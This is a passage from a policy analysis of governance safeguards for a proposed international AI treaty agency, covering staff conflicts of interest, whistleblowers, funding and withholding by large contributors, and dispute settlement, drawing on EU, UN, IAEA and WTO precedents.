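Company ties are a harder problem for AI than for chemical weapons, because so few people have the relevant experience. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, but think the group critical to the most advanced work is probably in the hundreds. They cite the head of an Amazon research lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to build an advanced model.

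Companies often pay AI experts partly in shares. Suppose an expert joins the agency and keeps $2 million of shares in a former employer. If the agency paused a class of training runs and those shares fell by a fifth, the expert would lose $400,000, which could easily be more than a year's salary. An employee who knew about the pause in advance could also make money by betting against the company.

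The usual remedy for conflicts of interest is recusal, where employees stay out of decisions about companies in which they have a financial interest. This works for an inspection of one data centre but fails for a change to the training threshold, which affects every large AI company at once. A blind trust, in which someone else manages the investments, doesn't help much if the owner knows that the trust still holds the shares. The simplest safe rule for senior staff is to require them to sell their shares.

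That would put off some good candidates, especially if they had to sell at a bad time or pay a lot of tax. American law makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in decisions that affect their own financial interests, with an exception for small holdings, but it partly addresses this problem by letting those who have to sell investments postpone the tax on their gains. An AI treaty could ask members to offer something similar.

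Government institutes already recruit from the companies whose models they test. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, had led a research team at OpenAI. Neither appointment is evidence of bias, and an institute without such people might not understand what a company showed it. But their experience also makes it easy for them to return to well-paid industry jobs, so rules on owning shares aren't enough on their own.

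Christoph gives the most attention to this danger. He lists covert influence by technology companies among the ways his proposed organisation, IAIGO, could fail. To counter it, he proposes rotating oversight staff, "strict conflict of interest policies" and an independent watchdog that includes civil society groups. He doesn't say what the policies would forbid.

His design openly gives companies a lot of influence. IAIGO's council would include business leaders, and the scientific board that approves research proposals would have members from companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. These members could end up judging their own employers' projects, or those of competitors. He also suggests that Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business could help develop the system for tracking chips, although Nvidia sells the chips it would track and Amazon rents them out. Members of the scientific board must wait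 two years between terms, but this rule doesn't stop someone from joining the board right after leaving an AI company.

The EU took the opposite approach when it set up a scientific panel to advise its AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, panel members must be independent of any AI provider and must publicly declare their interests. This rules out current company researchers, who may know things that nobody else does. An agency could still question them as witnesses without giving them a vote.

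A strict rule might be easier to apply under a worldwide ban than it is today. The MIRI drafters expect that some researchers would lose their jobs, and point to a centre set up in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. An AI agency could hire some of these researchers, and many of them would have fewer offers from industry.

### The fall of the Santer Commission

The European Commission learned some of these lessons from a scandal. In 1998 Paul van Buitenen, one of its auditors, gave members of the European Parliament documents about fraud and favouritism. The Commission, then led by Jacques Santer, suspended him on half pay. Parliament pressed for an inquiry by five independent experts, who reported in March 1999. They found that Édith Cresson, the commissioner for research, had given her dentist a job he was not suited for. They also complained that it was hard to find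 anyone in the Commission with "the slightest sense of responsibility".

Cresson refused to resign, and Santer had no power to dismiss her. Parliament could remove only the whole Commission, which required two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all its members. All twenty commissioners resigned within hours of the report, including those accused of nothing. If a treaty allows only the whole governing body to be removed, honest members of that body have a reason to cover up a colleague's misconduct.

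The EU then set up an anti-fraud office, OLAF, in 1999. It sits inside the Commission but investigates independently. The Commission's president can now make an individual commissioner resign. New staff regulations in 2004 strengthened the rules on conflicts of interest and whistleblowing. Officials must report any job they plan to take within two years of leaving, and their institution can forbid it if it conflicts with their recent work.

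José Manuel Barroso, a former president of the European Commission, joined Goldman Sachs in 2016, twenty months after leaving office and two months after his cooling-off period ended. The move was embarrassing, and in 2018 the Commission extended the period from eighteen months to two years for commissioners and three for presidents. For an AI agency, two years could be a sensible minimum, since confidential knowledge of training methods probably loses much of its value in that time.

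### Whether whistleblowers inside the agency are safe

Article X of both MIRI drafts protects whistleblowers who, in good faith, give the agency or a member government credible information about violations of the agreement or other activities that pose "a serious risk of human extinction". It forbids dismissing, threatening or prosecuting them, cancels secrecy contracts that would prevent such reports, and offers them and their families asylum. This would protect an engineer who discovers a secret training run much better than anything in the IAEA's safeguards agreements.

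The clause is less useful to someone who works for the agency. Suppose an analyst on the technical staff discovers that the Director-General has been granting exemptions to companies in which the Director-General owns shares. The clause covers her as an employee, but nothing in Article III stops the Director-General from owning shares, and neither draft requires equal treatment for similar applicants. Unless an exemption was dangerous enough to threaten human extinction, she may have no violation to report.

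Reports of other kinds of abuse might also qualify for protection. Both drafts require the agency to protect confidential information, so an employee who reported a colleague for selling secrets would have a good argument. Revealing a whistleblower's identity is expressly a violation. The drafters' examples of what people might report are illegal training runs, hidden chips, chips diverted from factories and banned research. The agency exists to catch all of these offences, which suggests that the drafters weren't thinking about offences by the agency itself.

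The analyst would also have little recourse if the Director-General dismissed her. The duty to prevent retaliation falls on member states, not the agency. She could complain to the executive council, but the penalties in Article XI include extra monitoring, loss of AI hardware and sanctions, which make sense only against a country. The host country's courts would probably refuse to hear her case if the country had granted the agency immunity. Neither draft's Article III creates a staff tribunal.

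Even making the report could be risky. The agency runs the confidential channels through its information division, and Article III lets the Director-General disband divisions. The whistleblower could go to a member government instead, and the clause would protect her if her report qualified. But that government might use her information against a rival, and a spy could use the same route while claiming to be a whistleblower.

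The EU's 2004 rules handle this better. An official who suspects wrongdoing can report it to a superior or directly to OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office. If nothing happens within a set time, the official can go to the heads of other EU institutions or to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints against EU institutions. The rules forbid retaliation in both cases. An AI treaty could copy this by extending Article X to cover abuse of the agency's powers, making it bind the agency as well as its members, and sending reports about the Director-General to an inspector whom the Director-General can't dismiss.

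## Checking who pays and who can cut off the money

An inspector whom the Director-General can't dismiss still depends on whoever sets the inspector's budget, and the agency depends on the countries that fund it. If the agency started to favour one country's companies, the other members could refuse to pay until it stopped. But a large contributor could also threaten to withhold money to stop an honest investigation. José Bustani said the United States made such a threat when it wanted him removed from the chemical weapons organisation.

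A good funding clause lets the members collectively withhold money from an agency that misbehaves, but makes it hard for any single member to cut off the agency's funding. Whether a clause can do both depends largely on where the money comes from.

### Four sources of money

Most international agencies rely on assessed contributions, which give the largest payers leverage. The United Nations bases each country's share on national income, with reductions for poor and indebted countries. For 2025 to 2027, the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets the share of the United States at 22%, China at 20.004%, Japan at 6.93% and Germany at 5.692%. No country pays more than 22% or less than 0.001%. The 97 countries with the lowest shares, a majority of the UN's 193 members, together pay less than 0.5%.

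Large payers understandably resent this. Schaefer (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the UN charges the United States more for its regular and peacekeeping budgets than it charges 184 other countries combined. The countries at the bottom of the scale each pay less than $40,000 and have the same vote in the General Assembly.

Voluntary gifts give donors leverage, especially when they earmark the money for particular uses. Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026) puts the voluntary share of the UN's funding at nearly three quarters. The IAEA is less exposed, with a regular budget of somewhat over €400 million a year. But it depends on gifts for much of its nuclear security work and for technical help to poorer members, which has a target of roughly €100 million a year. The extra inspections under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran cost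 about €9 million a year and were also funded by gifts at first, so donors could have ended them by withholding the money. In an AI agency, a government could also use gifts to pay for extra monitoring only at its rivals' data centres.

Fees on chips or licences would make the agency less dependent on governments. The World Intellectual Property Organization, which handles international patent applications, gets more than 90% of its income from fees, so it loses little when a member withholds its dues. If factories made five million advanced AI chips a year, a fee of $100 a chip would raise $500 million and add well under 1% to the price of a chip that sells for around $30,000.

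But the agency would depend on others to collect the fee. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, so the authorities there, or the American companies that order the chips, could interrupt the agency's income. The EU has partly solved this problem. Its members collect customs duties for it and keep a quarter in return, but a member that fails to collect still owes the money. Britain let importers undervalue Chinese clothes and shoes for years, and it paid more than €2 billion after the EU's Court of Justice ruled against it.

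Fees can also give the agency bad incentives. An agency funded by chip fees would lose half its income if its council halved chip production, so its staff would have a reason to advise against the cut. Licence fees could make the agency too willing to approve training runs, unless it charged the same fee whether it approved or refused.

An endowment is a large sum that members pay at the start and the agency invests. At a return of 4% a year, an endowment of $12.5 billion would produce $500 million annually. No country could then cut off the agency's funding, but members also couldn't use the budget to discipline it, and whoever managed the investments would gain influence. They might, for example, buy shares in AI companies. A smaller reserve, enough for about a year, would protect the agency from sudden pressure, but the agency would still depend on its members in the long run.

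### Who pays under the published drafts

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the September text, requires all parties to pay shares derived from the UN scale. The conference of all parties adopts the budget, and the executive council sets the minimum and maximum shares. With a budget of $500 million, a small country paying the UN's minimum share would owe $5,000. If a council majority raised the minimum to 0.1%, the same country would owe $500,000, which could drive it out of the treaty. Lowering the maximum would reduce the leverage of the United States and China but increase everyone else's bill. It would be safer to write both limits into the treaty.

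The September text also allows donations for AI safety research and for helping members build expertise and use safe AI. It doesn't list inspections among the purposes, so a donor would have no clear right to pay for extra inspections of a rival. This safeguard may be unintentional, but it is useful.

Under the November agreement by Scher and colleagues, only members of the executive council would pay assessed contributions. The United States and China, as its first members, would split the bill and adopt the budget by consensus. It seems fair that other countries wouldn't have to pay for an agency in which they have no vote, but they would also have no money to withhold if the agency mistreated them.

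The consensus rule also gives any council member a legal way to shut the agency down. Refusing to pay breaks the agreement, but a member is allowed to vote against next year's budget. The article on the agency's organs and funding doesn't provide for a year without a budget. Under the EU's treaties, the institutions can generally spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month until they agree on a new one. The November draft could copy this rule in a sentence.

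Christoph gives the most detailed funding plan. Member states would provide 70% of IAIGO's core budget, under a formula based on national income and AI capacity. Private partners and an endowment would provide the other 30%. The main AI powers and leading technology companies would contribute equally to a separate fund for safety research and the global system for tracking computing power. The companies would pay for up to half of the system that tracks them, and could slow it down by paying late. Both the General Assembly and the executive council must approve the annual budget, so the business leaders on the council would also have a say. The plan includes an emergency reserve but no rule for members that stop paying.

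The other designs leave the funding rules open. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, expect member states to support the laboratory collectively, but they don't specify how much each state pays, who adopts the budget or who checks the accounts. They also expect MAGIC's advanced AI to eventually generate enormous economic value. If the laboratory kept any of that income, its members could no longer control it by refusing to pay. Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe five institutions, including a laboratory with its own computing centre, but don't explain how to fund them. The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* has no funding rule either.

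### What happens when the United States stops paying

Suppose an AI agency needs $500 million a year. In the September version, every UN member has joined and pays its UN share. In the November version, the United States and China pay half each, which is one way they might divide the bill. If a country with share s of the budget stops paying, the others have to increase their contributions to fill the gap:

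increase for the other payers = s ÷ (1 − s)

| | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| American contribution | $110 million (22%) | $250 million (50%) |
| Money left if the United States withholds | $390 million | $250 million |
| Increase the other payers would need | 28% | 100% |
| Money left if China withholds too | $290 million | Nothing |

The September conference could fill the gap without changing any member's percentage share by adopting a budget of $641 million, knowing that only 78% of it would be paid. Japan would then pay $44.4 million instead of $34.7 million. The United States couldn't block this alone, but the other members might object to covering its unpaid share. Article III has no penalty for non-payment, so the United States would keep its council seat and its vote.

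It's unclear whether an ally could fill the gap with a gift, because the draft's list of purposes for gifts doesn't include inspections. The treaty could allow only unearmarked gifts to the general budget, capped at perhaps 5% of the budget per donor. Several donors could then fill the gap together without any of them gaining much control over the agency.

If the United States stopped paying under the November draft, China would have to double its contribution to make up the difference. China could easily afford another $250 million, but the United States could veto any change to the official shares. If China paid anyway, the agency would depend entirely on one of the two countries it most needs to watch. Other parties have no duty to contribute, and the draft has no procedure for accepting their money. The United States and China would still have their own verification efforts, so losing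 the agency would probably harm the monitoring of third countries most.

Even a short interruption could be dangerous, because a forbidden training run may take only a few weeks. A $500 million reserve would replace the missing American money for about four and a half years in the September version and for two years in the November version.

### Withholding at the UN, the IAEA and the WTO

The United States paid the UN nothing in 2025 and about $160 million early in 2026, according to Arab News' *US pays about $160m of the nearly $4 billion it owes*. That spring, UN officials warned that the regular budget had only enough cash to last until mid-August. The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt* then reported that Washington was preparing a larger payment. Most of the planned payment probably arrived, because US debt to the regular budget fell from $2.04 billion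 in May to $1.31 billion at the end of September.

The United States owed the UN $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). Part of this debt builds up automatically, because a 1994 American law caps the country's share of peacekeeping costs at 25% while the UN charges 26.15%. A treaty can set a country's share, but the country's legislature still has to provide the money.

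The UN's 2026 regular budget is 15% smaller than the previous one and cuts staffing by 19%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform*. In June 2026 the General Assembly also changed its financial rules to ease the cash shortage temporarily. Under the UN Charter, members with long arrears lose their vote in the General Assembly, but this penalty had not prevented the shortage.

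Some of the withholding was selective. The Jerusalem Post reports $153.4 million in what Washington calls "policy-based withholdings", including $10.6 million meant for the Human Rights Council. A country that does this chooses which of the agency's activities to pay for, as if its assessed contribution were an earmarked gift.

The pressure seems to have had some effect. In February 2026 the American ambassador said an upcoming payment was partly "in recognition of some of the reforms" (The Express Tribune, 2026). AP's *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026) describes the payments planned in August as the administration's largest since it demanded sweeping reforms in exchange for its support.

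Withholding had worked before. In 1985 Congress voted to cut the American contribution to 20% of the UN budget unless large payers got more votes on spending. The next year the General Assembly agreed to seek consensus on the budget. In 1999 Congress offered to pay $926 million in arrears in return for reforms and a smaller American share, and in 2000 the Assembly lowered the maximum share from 25% to 22%. Some of these reforms were probably sensible, and a country that pays a fifth of the budget can reasonably expect a say in how the UN spends it. But a country could also withhold money to make an AI agency drop an investigation.

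Other countries often pay late too. By early December 2025, only 145 of the UN's 193 members had paid that year's dues in full, according to UN News (2025). China paid at the end of October, and in August 2026 it was again missing from the list of countries that had paid in full. So the only two countries that would fund the November draft's agency both habitually pay the UN late.

In January 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to stop participating in or funding 66 international organisations, including 31 UN bodies. The IAEA and the WTO were not on the list, though the United States has used money to pressure both.

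In 1982, a year after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, the IAEA's General Conference rejected the credentials of the Israeli delegation. The United States, which pays about a quarter of the regular budget, walked out and suspended its payments. It returned in 1983, after the agency confirmed that Israel was still a full member. The dispute, which wasn't about any inspection, showed that the agency's largest payer would cut off money for political reasons. Even in normal years the United States tends to pay late, because Congress funds dues to many international agencies from the budget year that starts in October.

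The United States held up the WTO's 2020 budget until other members accepted tight limits on spending for the appeal body, to which it was already blocking appointments. In 2025 it paused its contributions, which cover about 11% of the WTO's budget, during a review of its membership in international organisations. The 2020 dispute is the more worrying precedent for an AI agency, because a country could use the same tactic to restrict funding for a court or an internal watchdog without cutting the rest of the agency's budget. A treaty could prevent this by fixing the funding of such bodies for several years at a time.

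### The EU's auditors and its yearly discharge

Members need to know how the agency spends its money to have good reasons for withholding funds. In the EU, the European Court of Auditors checks spending. It has one member from each EU country. Each serves a six-year term, and only the Court of Justice can remove them. Each year the auditors test a sample of payments and publish the results. For 2023 they estimated that errors affected 5.6% of spending.

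The European Parliament then votes on discharge, its formal approval of how the Commission and other EU bodies carried out that year's budget. In December 1998 it refused discharge for the 1996 budget, three months before the Santer Commission resigned.

More recently, in October 2022, the European Parliament refused to sign off on the 2020 accounts of Frontex, the EU's border agency, after an anti-fraud investigation found serious misconduct by managers over illegal pushbacks of migrants. The director had already resigned that April. Parliament can therefore use a vote on the accounts to object to abuse of power as well as waste.

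A refusal has no automatic legal consequences, however, and the vote works best against officials who can lose their jobs. Parliament has refused discharge to the Council, where national governments meet, for every budget since 2009, with little effect.

Among the AI designs, only IAIGO clearly provides for an independent audit. Outside firms would check its accounts every quarter, it would publish its major expenditures, and a committee of its General Assembly would oversee its finances. Christoph doesn't say who would hire the auditors. They might also work for the technology companies that help fund IAIGO, which would give the auditors a reason to overlook any favours IAIGO did for those companies.

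Article III of both MIRI drafts leaves finance to a technical staff division that the Director-General can disband, and it has no audit clause. The IAEA's General Conference appoints an external auditor, usually the head of a member country's national audit office. The September draft could easily give its own conference the same power.

An AI agency's auditors should also compare its decisions with its income. They could check whether countries that gave money received more exemptions, or whether the agency inspected a country less often after it threatened to withhold its dues. Such a pattern would help other members decide what to investigate, though it wouldn't prove a corrupt deal. Some figures would have to stay confidential, because a list of inspections could help a country hide a data centre.

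The November draft has no assembly that could receive such a report. The auditors could send it to all the parties instead, and the countries outside the council could vote on discharge. The United States and China might ignore the result, but the Director-General would find that harder, especially if a refusal to grant discharge triggered an independent investigation.

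## Checking who settles disputes between member states

Auditors can show that an agency has favoured some countries over others, but they can't settle a dispute between two members. If one country accuses another of breaking the agreement, someone has to rule on the complaint, or the stronger country will probably get its way.

Some treaties leave the countries in a dispute to negotiate. Others let a political council decide, with other governments voting on the complaint. A dispute can also go to arbitrators, who are independent judges appointed for a single case, or to a standing court, which has permanent judges.

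A weak country bringing a complaint most needs to know whether the country it accuses can block a ruling. International courts can normally hear a case only if both countries consent. Under compulsory jurisdiction, countries consent in advance, usually when they join the treaty.

| Method | Who decides | Can the accused country prevent a ruling? | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The countries themselves | Yes | 2023 compute-cap treaty |
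| Political council | Other governments | In the November MIRI draft, yes if it sits on the council; in the September draft, only with enough allies | Both MIRI drafts |
| Arbitration | Judges appointed for one case | Yes, unless it agreed to arbitration in advance | IAEA safeguards agreements |
| Standing court | Permanent judges | No, if jurisdiction is compulsory | EU |

Article XII of the 2023 compute-cap treaty requires countries in a dispute to consult each other and settle it by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. It refers to Article 33 of the UN Charter, which lists mediation, arbitration and courts among those means. If the accused country rejects all of these, the procedure ends. The clause is weak but common, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no dispute clause.

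CIGI's framework convention and Christoph's IAIGO leave enforcement to a political council. *A Narrow Path* includes a tribunal, but its executive summary doesn't explain who would appoint the judges. The MIRI drafts describe their procedure in enough detail to test it on a case.

### A complaint about a wrecked data centre

Article XI is almost identical in the two MIRI drafts. A country with a complaint notifies the accused country, the Director-General and the executive council. The accused country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If this doesn't resolve the matter, the complaining country can ask the council for help. The council may have the technical staff gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If the council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware,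 call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions, the attacks on forbidden AI projects that Article XII allows.

Suppose American government hackers wreck a data centre in Malaysia. The United States says it had credible evidence of a secret training run. Malaysia says the chips were only running existing models for customers, which the agreement allows. Malaysia then uses its express right under Article XI to complain that the United States misused Article XII.

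The United States acknowledges the complaint the next day. Four days later it sends a one-page letter saying that its evidence is secret. This arguably meets both deadlines, because Article XI sets no standard for a clarification. Malaysia then turns to the council. Scher and colleagues hope the procedure is fast enough for countries to wait for a ruling before they attack, but its time limits cover only the accused country's reply, not the council's ruling.

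Under the November draft, Malaysia almost certainly gets no ruling. The council must review every Protective Action, but its "proactive" decisions require consensus, so the United States would have to agree to a finding against itself. Malaysia could argue that a finding on a complaint is reactive, not proactive, but the draft provides no other voting rule. Malaysia could also invite the technical staff to examine the ruined servers. Their report might embarrass the United States, but the staff can't turn it into a ruling.

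China could also refuse to clear the United States, which would leave the legality of the attack undecided. Article XII bans retaliation only against attacks that meet its conditions, so if Malaysia responded by taxing American imports, it would be unclear whether Malaysia was breaking the agreement. The council could settle that question, too, only if both of its members agreed.

Malaysia does better under the September text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The United States has only one of fifteen votes. It can vote on its own case, but with full attendance it would need seven other members to vote with it to defeat the complaint. Some governments would probably prefer to abstain, and the draft's rule about abstentions is unclear. The result would depend on that rule if seven members voted for Malaysia, four voted against and four abstained.

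Under the September text, the council must also report its review to the conference of all the parties, so every member would see how it had handled the case, even if it cleared the United States for political reasons. The November text drops both this duty and the conference.

Winning the dispute might not help Malaysia much under either draft. The listed penalties suit a country that has trained a forbidden model, not one that has attacked an innocent data centre. The council could order the United States to surrender chips or, absurdly, recommend Protective Actions against it. Article XI doesn't mention compensation. Adding a sentence that requires a country to pay for damage from an unjustified attack would help Malaysia and make governments check their evidence more carefully.

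Majority voting also creates a danger, because eight governments could decide that a rival had broken the treaty and order it to give up its AI hardware. They would not have to hear its defence or publish their reasons, and the rival could not appeal. In the November draft, the United States and China could together do this to any other member. An independent judge would protect both the victim of an attack and a country that is falsely accused.

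Article XI also leaves a gap for complaints about the agency itself, because it has a country notify "another Party" of its concern. If the agency's technical staff unfairly blocked a Malaysian training run, Malaysia would have no other party to notify. It could still complain to the council, but the council oversees those staff.

### What the drafters left out of the Chemical Weapons Convention

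Both MIRI texts cite Articles IX, XII and XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention as models for this procedure. They shorten the Convention's ten-day limit for answering questions to five days, which makes sense for AI, but other changes weaken the protection for members.

Under Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the executive council can help countries settle a dispute by offering to mediate, asking them to start a procedure of their choice and recommending a time limit. The MIRI draft quotes this passage as its model but gives its own council a much larger role. That council helps in "adjudicating" complaints and can then punish the loser.

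In their commentary on Article XI, the drafters add that parties "are also encouraged" to take cases to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. The article itself doesn't mention the court, and the commentary omits the convention's condition that both sides must consent. Neither the United States nor China accepts the court's compulsory jurisdiction in general, so Malaysia couldn't sue either of them without that country's consent.

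Two other provisions of the convention, both in Article XIV, would help more. One covers disputes between a member and the organisation, not just disputes between members. The other lets the executive council or the conference ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on a legal question, if the UN General Assembly authorises the request. The opinion isn't binding, but it doesn't require the accused country's consent.

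The drafters also misdescribe Article XII of the convention, writing that it empowers the executive council to recommend remedies such as sanctions. The article gives this power to the conference of all the members, after the council has made its recommendations. The convention therefore has a small body investigate and a large one decide on collective measures. Both MIRI drafts give the two jobs to the council.

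Even a court with jurisdiction might not have helped Malaysia much against a superpower. In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the ICJ for arming rebels and mining its harbours. The United States, which at the time accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction, argued that the court couldn't hear the case. After losing that argument, it stopped taking part and withdrew its acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction. In 1986 the court rejected the US claim of self-defence and found that the United States had used force illegally. The United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and Nicaragua never received compensation. But the ruling gave other governments an independent judgment on the facts and the law, which the November draft would not provide.

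The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement is more practical. If a country and the agency can't settle a dispute over it, either can demand arbitration. Each names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If a side hasn't named anyone within thirty days, the president of the ICJ can do it instead, so neither side can prevent a ruling by refusing to take part. But the governments on the IAEA's Board keep the most political decision, because the arbitrators can't review a Board finding that it is unable to verify that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons.

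### How WTO rulings became hard to block

The WTO went much further than the IAEA. Under its predecessor, GATT, a panel of experts heard each trade dispute, but the panel's report became binding only if all member countries agreed to adopt it, so the losing country could block it.

In 1995 the WTO reversed this rule. Its members adopt a panel's report automatically unless they all agree to reject it, a rule known as negative consensus. The winning country would have to agree to reject a report in its own favor, so in practice the losing country can't block adoption.

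A WTO dispute begins with talks between the two countries. If these fail, the complaining country can ask for a panel. The accused country can refuse the first request but not the second. On 24 November 2026 the United States refused Brazil's first request for a panel on extra American duties of 25% and 12.5%, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Brazil can ask again and get its panel.

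Once the panel has reported, either side can appeal to a permanent tribunal called the Appellate Body. Murrill explains in *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* that this body can uphold, change or reverse the panel's legal findings. The members then adopt the result unless they all agree to reject it (negative consensus). If the loser still doesn't comply, the winner can get permission to impose trade sanctions worth about as much as the harm it has suffered. A small country may gain little by taxing imports from a large one, but it still gets a binding ruling.

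### How one member stopped the appeals

The WTO's Appellate Body has seven seats, and three of its members hear each case. According to the WTO, Appellate Body members serve four-year terms, renewable once. Member governments appoint them by consensus, so any one government can block an appointment, though not a ruling.

The United States used this weakness in 2016, under President Obama, when it refused a second term to a South Korean judge because it disagreed with decisions he had joined. From 2017, under President Trump, it blocked the selection of all new judges. By October 2017 there were two vacancies, and a third was due in December (Intellectual Property Watch, 2017). When two more terms ended in December 2019, only one judge remained, and the Appellate Body could no longer hear new appeals. The last judge left in 2020.

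The American complaints were partly about procedure. Japan's trade ministry, METI, lists five complaints: the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline, let judges keep working on cases after their terms had ended, gave opinions on questions it didn't need to answer, reviewed the meaning of countries' own laws and treated its past rulings as precedents. The broader American complaint is that the judges created obligations governments had never accepted. In October 2026 the United States listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

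Some of these complaints had merit. Appeals often took longer than ninety days, though this was partly because cases were complicated and the workload was growing. The United States also had no realistic way to correct a ruling it thought wrong, because the members almost never agree to change the law. But if the judges' main fault was exceeding their mandate, stopping all appeals was a drastic response. It let every country that lost a case escape the result, including countries that had no complaint about the Appellate Body.

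Countries that lose a dispute at the World Trade Organization can escape the ruling by appealing, because members can't adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. The Library of Parliament's *Settling Disputes at the World Trade Organization* (2024) explains that countries can still get panel reports and appeal them, but nobody has been able to hear the appeals since December 2019. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void. The Wikipedia article *Appellate Body* reports 32 such appeals by April 2025.

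Indonesia, for example, appealed in December 2022 after losing a case the EU had brought over Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. The EU offered to send the appeal to arbitrators, but Indonesia didn't accept, according to the EU diplomatic service's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (EEAS, 2026). At the same meeting, the United States appealed against a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits, Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*.

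The WTO's dispute system still has some value. Howse, in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, takes a less gloomy view than most and notes that panels continue to follow the Appellate Body's past decisions. Countries also use panel reports to bargain. In November 2026, China and Türkiye asked for more time before members considered a report on Türkiye's treatment of Chinese electric vehicles, so they could keep looking for a settlement. Governments started 13 new disputes in 2025, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). That is still well below the almost 40 they started in 2018.

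### The interim arrangement and the failed reforms

In 2020 a group of WTO members set up a replacement, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). They agreed to have arbitrators hear appeals in disputes among them, under a little-used arbitration clause in the WTO's rules. Its arbitrators issued their first award in December 2022, in a case the EU had brought against Colombia over frozen fries. *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* (Pauwelyn, 2023) describes how the process works and how it differs from the old one.

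Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists 34 participants in March 2026, counting the EU as one. Counting its 27 countries as well brings the total to 61 of the WTO's 166 members. China, Japan, Britain and Brazil have joined, but the United States, India and Indonesia have not. According to Alchempro, the arrangement covered 59.5% of world trade when Vietnam joined, when it had slightly fewer members.

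Pelc, in *Can International Institutions Bypass Spoiler Members?*, finds that countries seem to join a dispute arrangement that leaves out an obstructing country mainly because they want to be able to bring challenges. This is encouraging for an AI agency because it means a court can attract members without the country that obstructs it. But the arrangement binds only countries that have joined, so it cannot help Brazil in its dispute with the United States. An AI version without the United States would not help Malaysia in a dispute with the United States either.

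The arrangement also repeats the old weakness, since one participant could presumably block the next appointments. When half of its ten arbitrators were replaced in June 2025, the participants chose the new ones by consensus, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *MPIA Update* (2025).

Attempts to repair the WTO's original dispute system have failed so far. In June 2022 ministers set 2024 as the deadline for reforming it. Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026) describes the talks that followed. A Guatemalan diplomat, Marco Molina, began coordinating them in February 2023, but his government reportedly fired him a year later. In July 2023 the United States circulated a paper with no proposals. Members missed the deadline, and by September 2026 the blog had found no reported movement on dispute settlement since December 2024.

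The ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 ended without a declaration or a work plan on reform, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026), which attributes this partly to the need for consensus. General reform talks have since become more focused, but the four tracks that the WTO (2026) described in October don't include dispute settlement, which members discuss separately. At one session in October, they considered making panel reports final, which would end appeals into the void. That would also change the rules, so the United States could block it too.

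On 24 November 2026, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start choosing new judges. The United States refused again.

### Clauses that would keep a court working

The WTO's founders stopped the loser from blocking a ruling but let it block the judges. Any court whose judges need unanimous approval has this weakness. If a court has n seats with terms of T years ending at regular intervals, and it needs q judges to hear a case, a country that blocks every appointment can disable it within

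(n − q + 1) × T ÷ n years

For the Appellate Body, this gives 5 × 4 ÷ 7, or about 2.9 years. The first blocked vacancy opened in June 2017, and appeals stopped two and a half years later. With nine-year terms, it would last about 6.4 years, longer than a US presidential term. But longer terms only delay the problem, and they also keep bad judges in office longer.

A better clause would keep judges in office until their successors arrive, as the International Court of Justice does. A government then couldn't empty the court by blocking new judges. But a country that liked a retiring judge could keep that judge in office by rejecting every successor. Limiting the extension to perhaps two years would help, provided the treaty also had another way to fill the seat.

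If member states can't agree on a judge within sixty days, the treaty could let them choose one by a two-thirds vote, or let the president of the International Court of Justice choose from a list of qualified people. Either method would break the deadlock, but a government might have to accept rulings from a judge it had opposed, and the court's president might choose someone who knows little about AI. The treaty could also make the first ruling final if no appeal court could hear the case within ninety days. Any mistakes would then stand, which could be costly if the ruling ordered a country to destroy its chips.

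Judges should serve a single term, like the president of the European Central Bank. But a court that nobody can block might exceed its powers, as the United States says the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body did. Members could be allowed to overturn a particular interpretation by a three-quarters vote. That would give an aggrieved country an alternative to closing the court, though a powerful country could also pressure others to overturn a ruling it disliked.

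Barring countries from voting on their own cases isn't enough. The rule would be sensible in the September council, where fourteen members would remain. In the November council, the United States and China would each be the other's only judge.

The biggest drawback of a strong court is that the United States and China might refuse to join. But hostile governments have accepted neutral judges before. In 1981, after the hostage crisis, the United States and Iran set up a claims tribunal in The Hague with three judges from each side and three from other countries. An outside official could appoint the neutral judges if the two sides couldn't agree on them. In 1984, two of the Iranian judges physically attacked a Swedish colleague. The tribunal continued, and it has decided or otherwise closed thousands of claims, helped by an account of Iranian money from which American claimants could collect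 their awards.

### Compulsory jurisdiction in the EU

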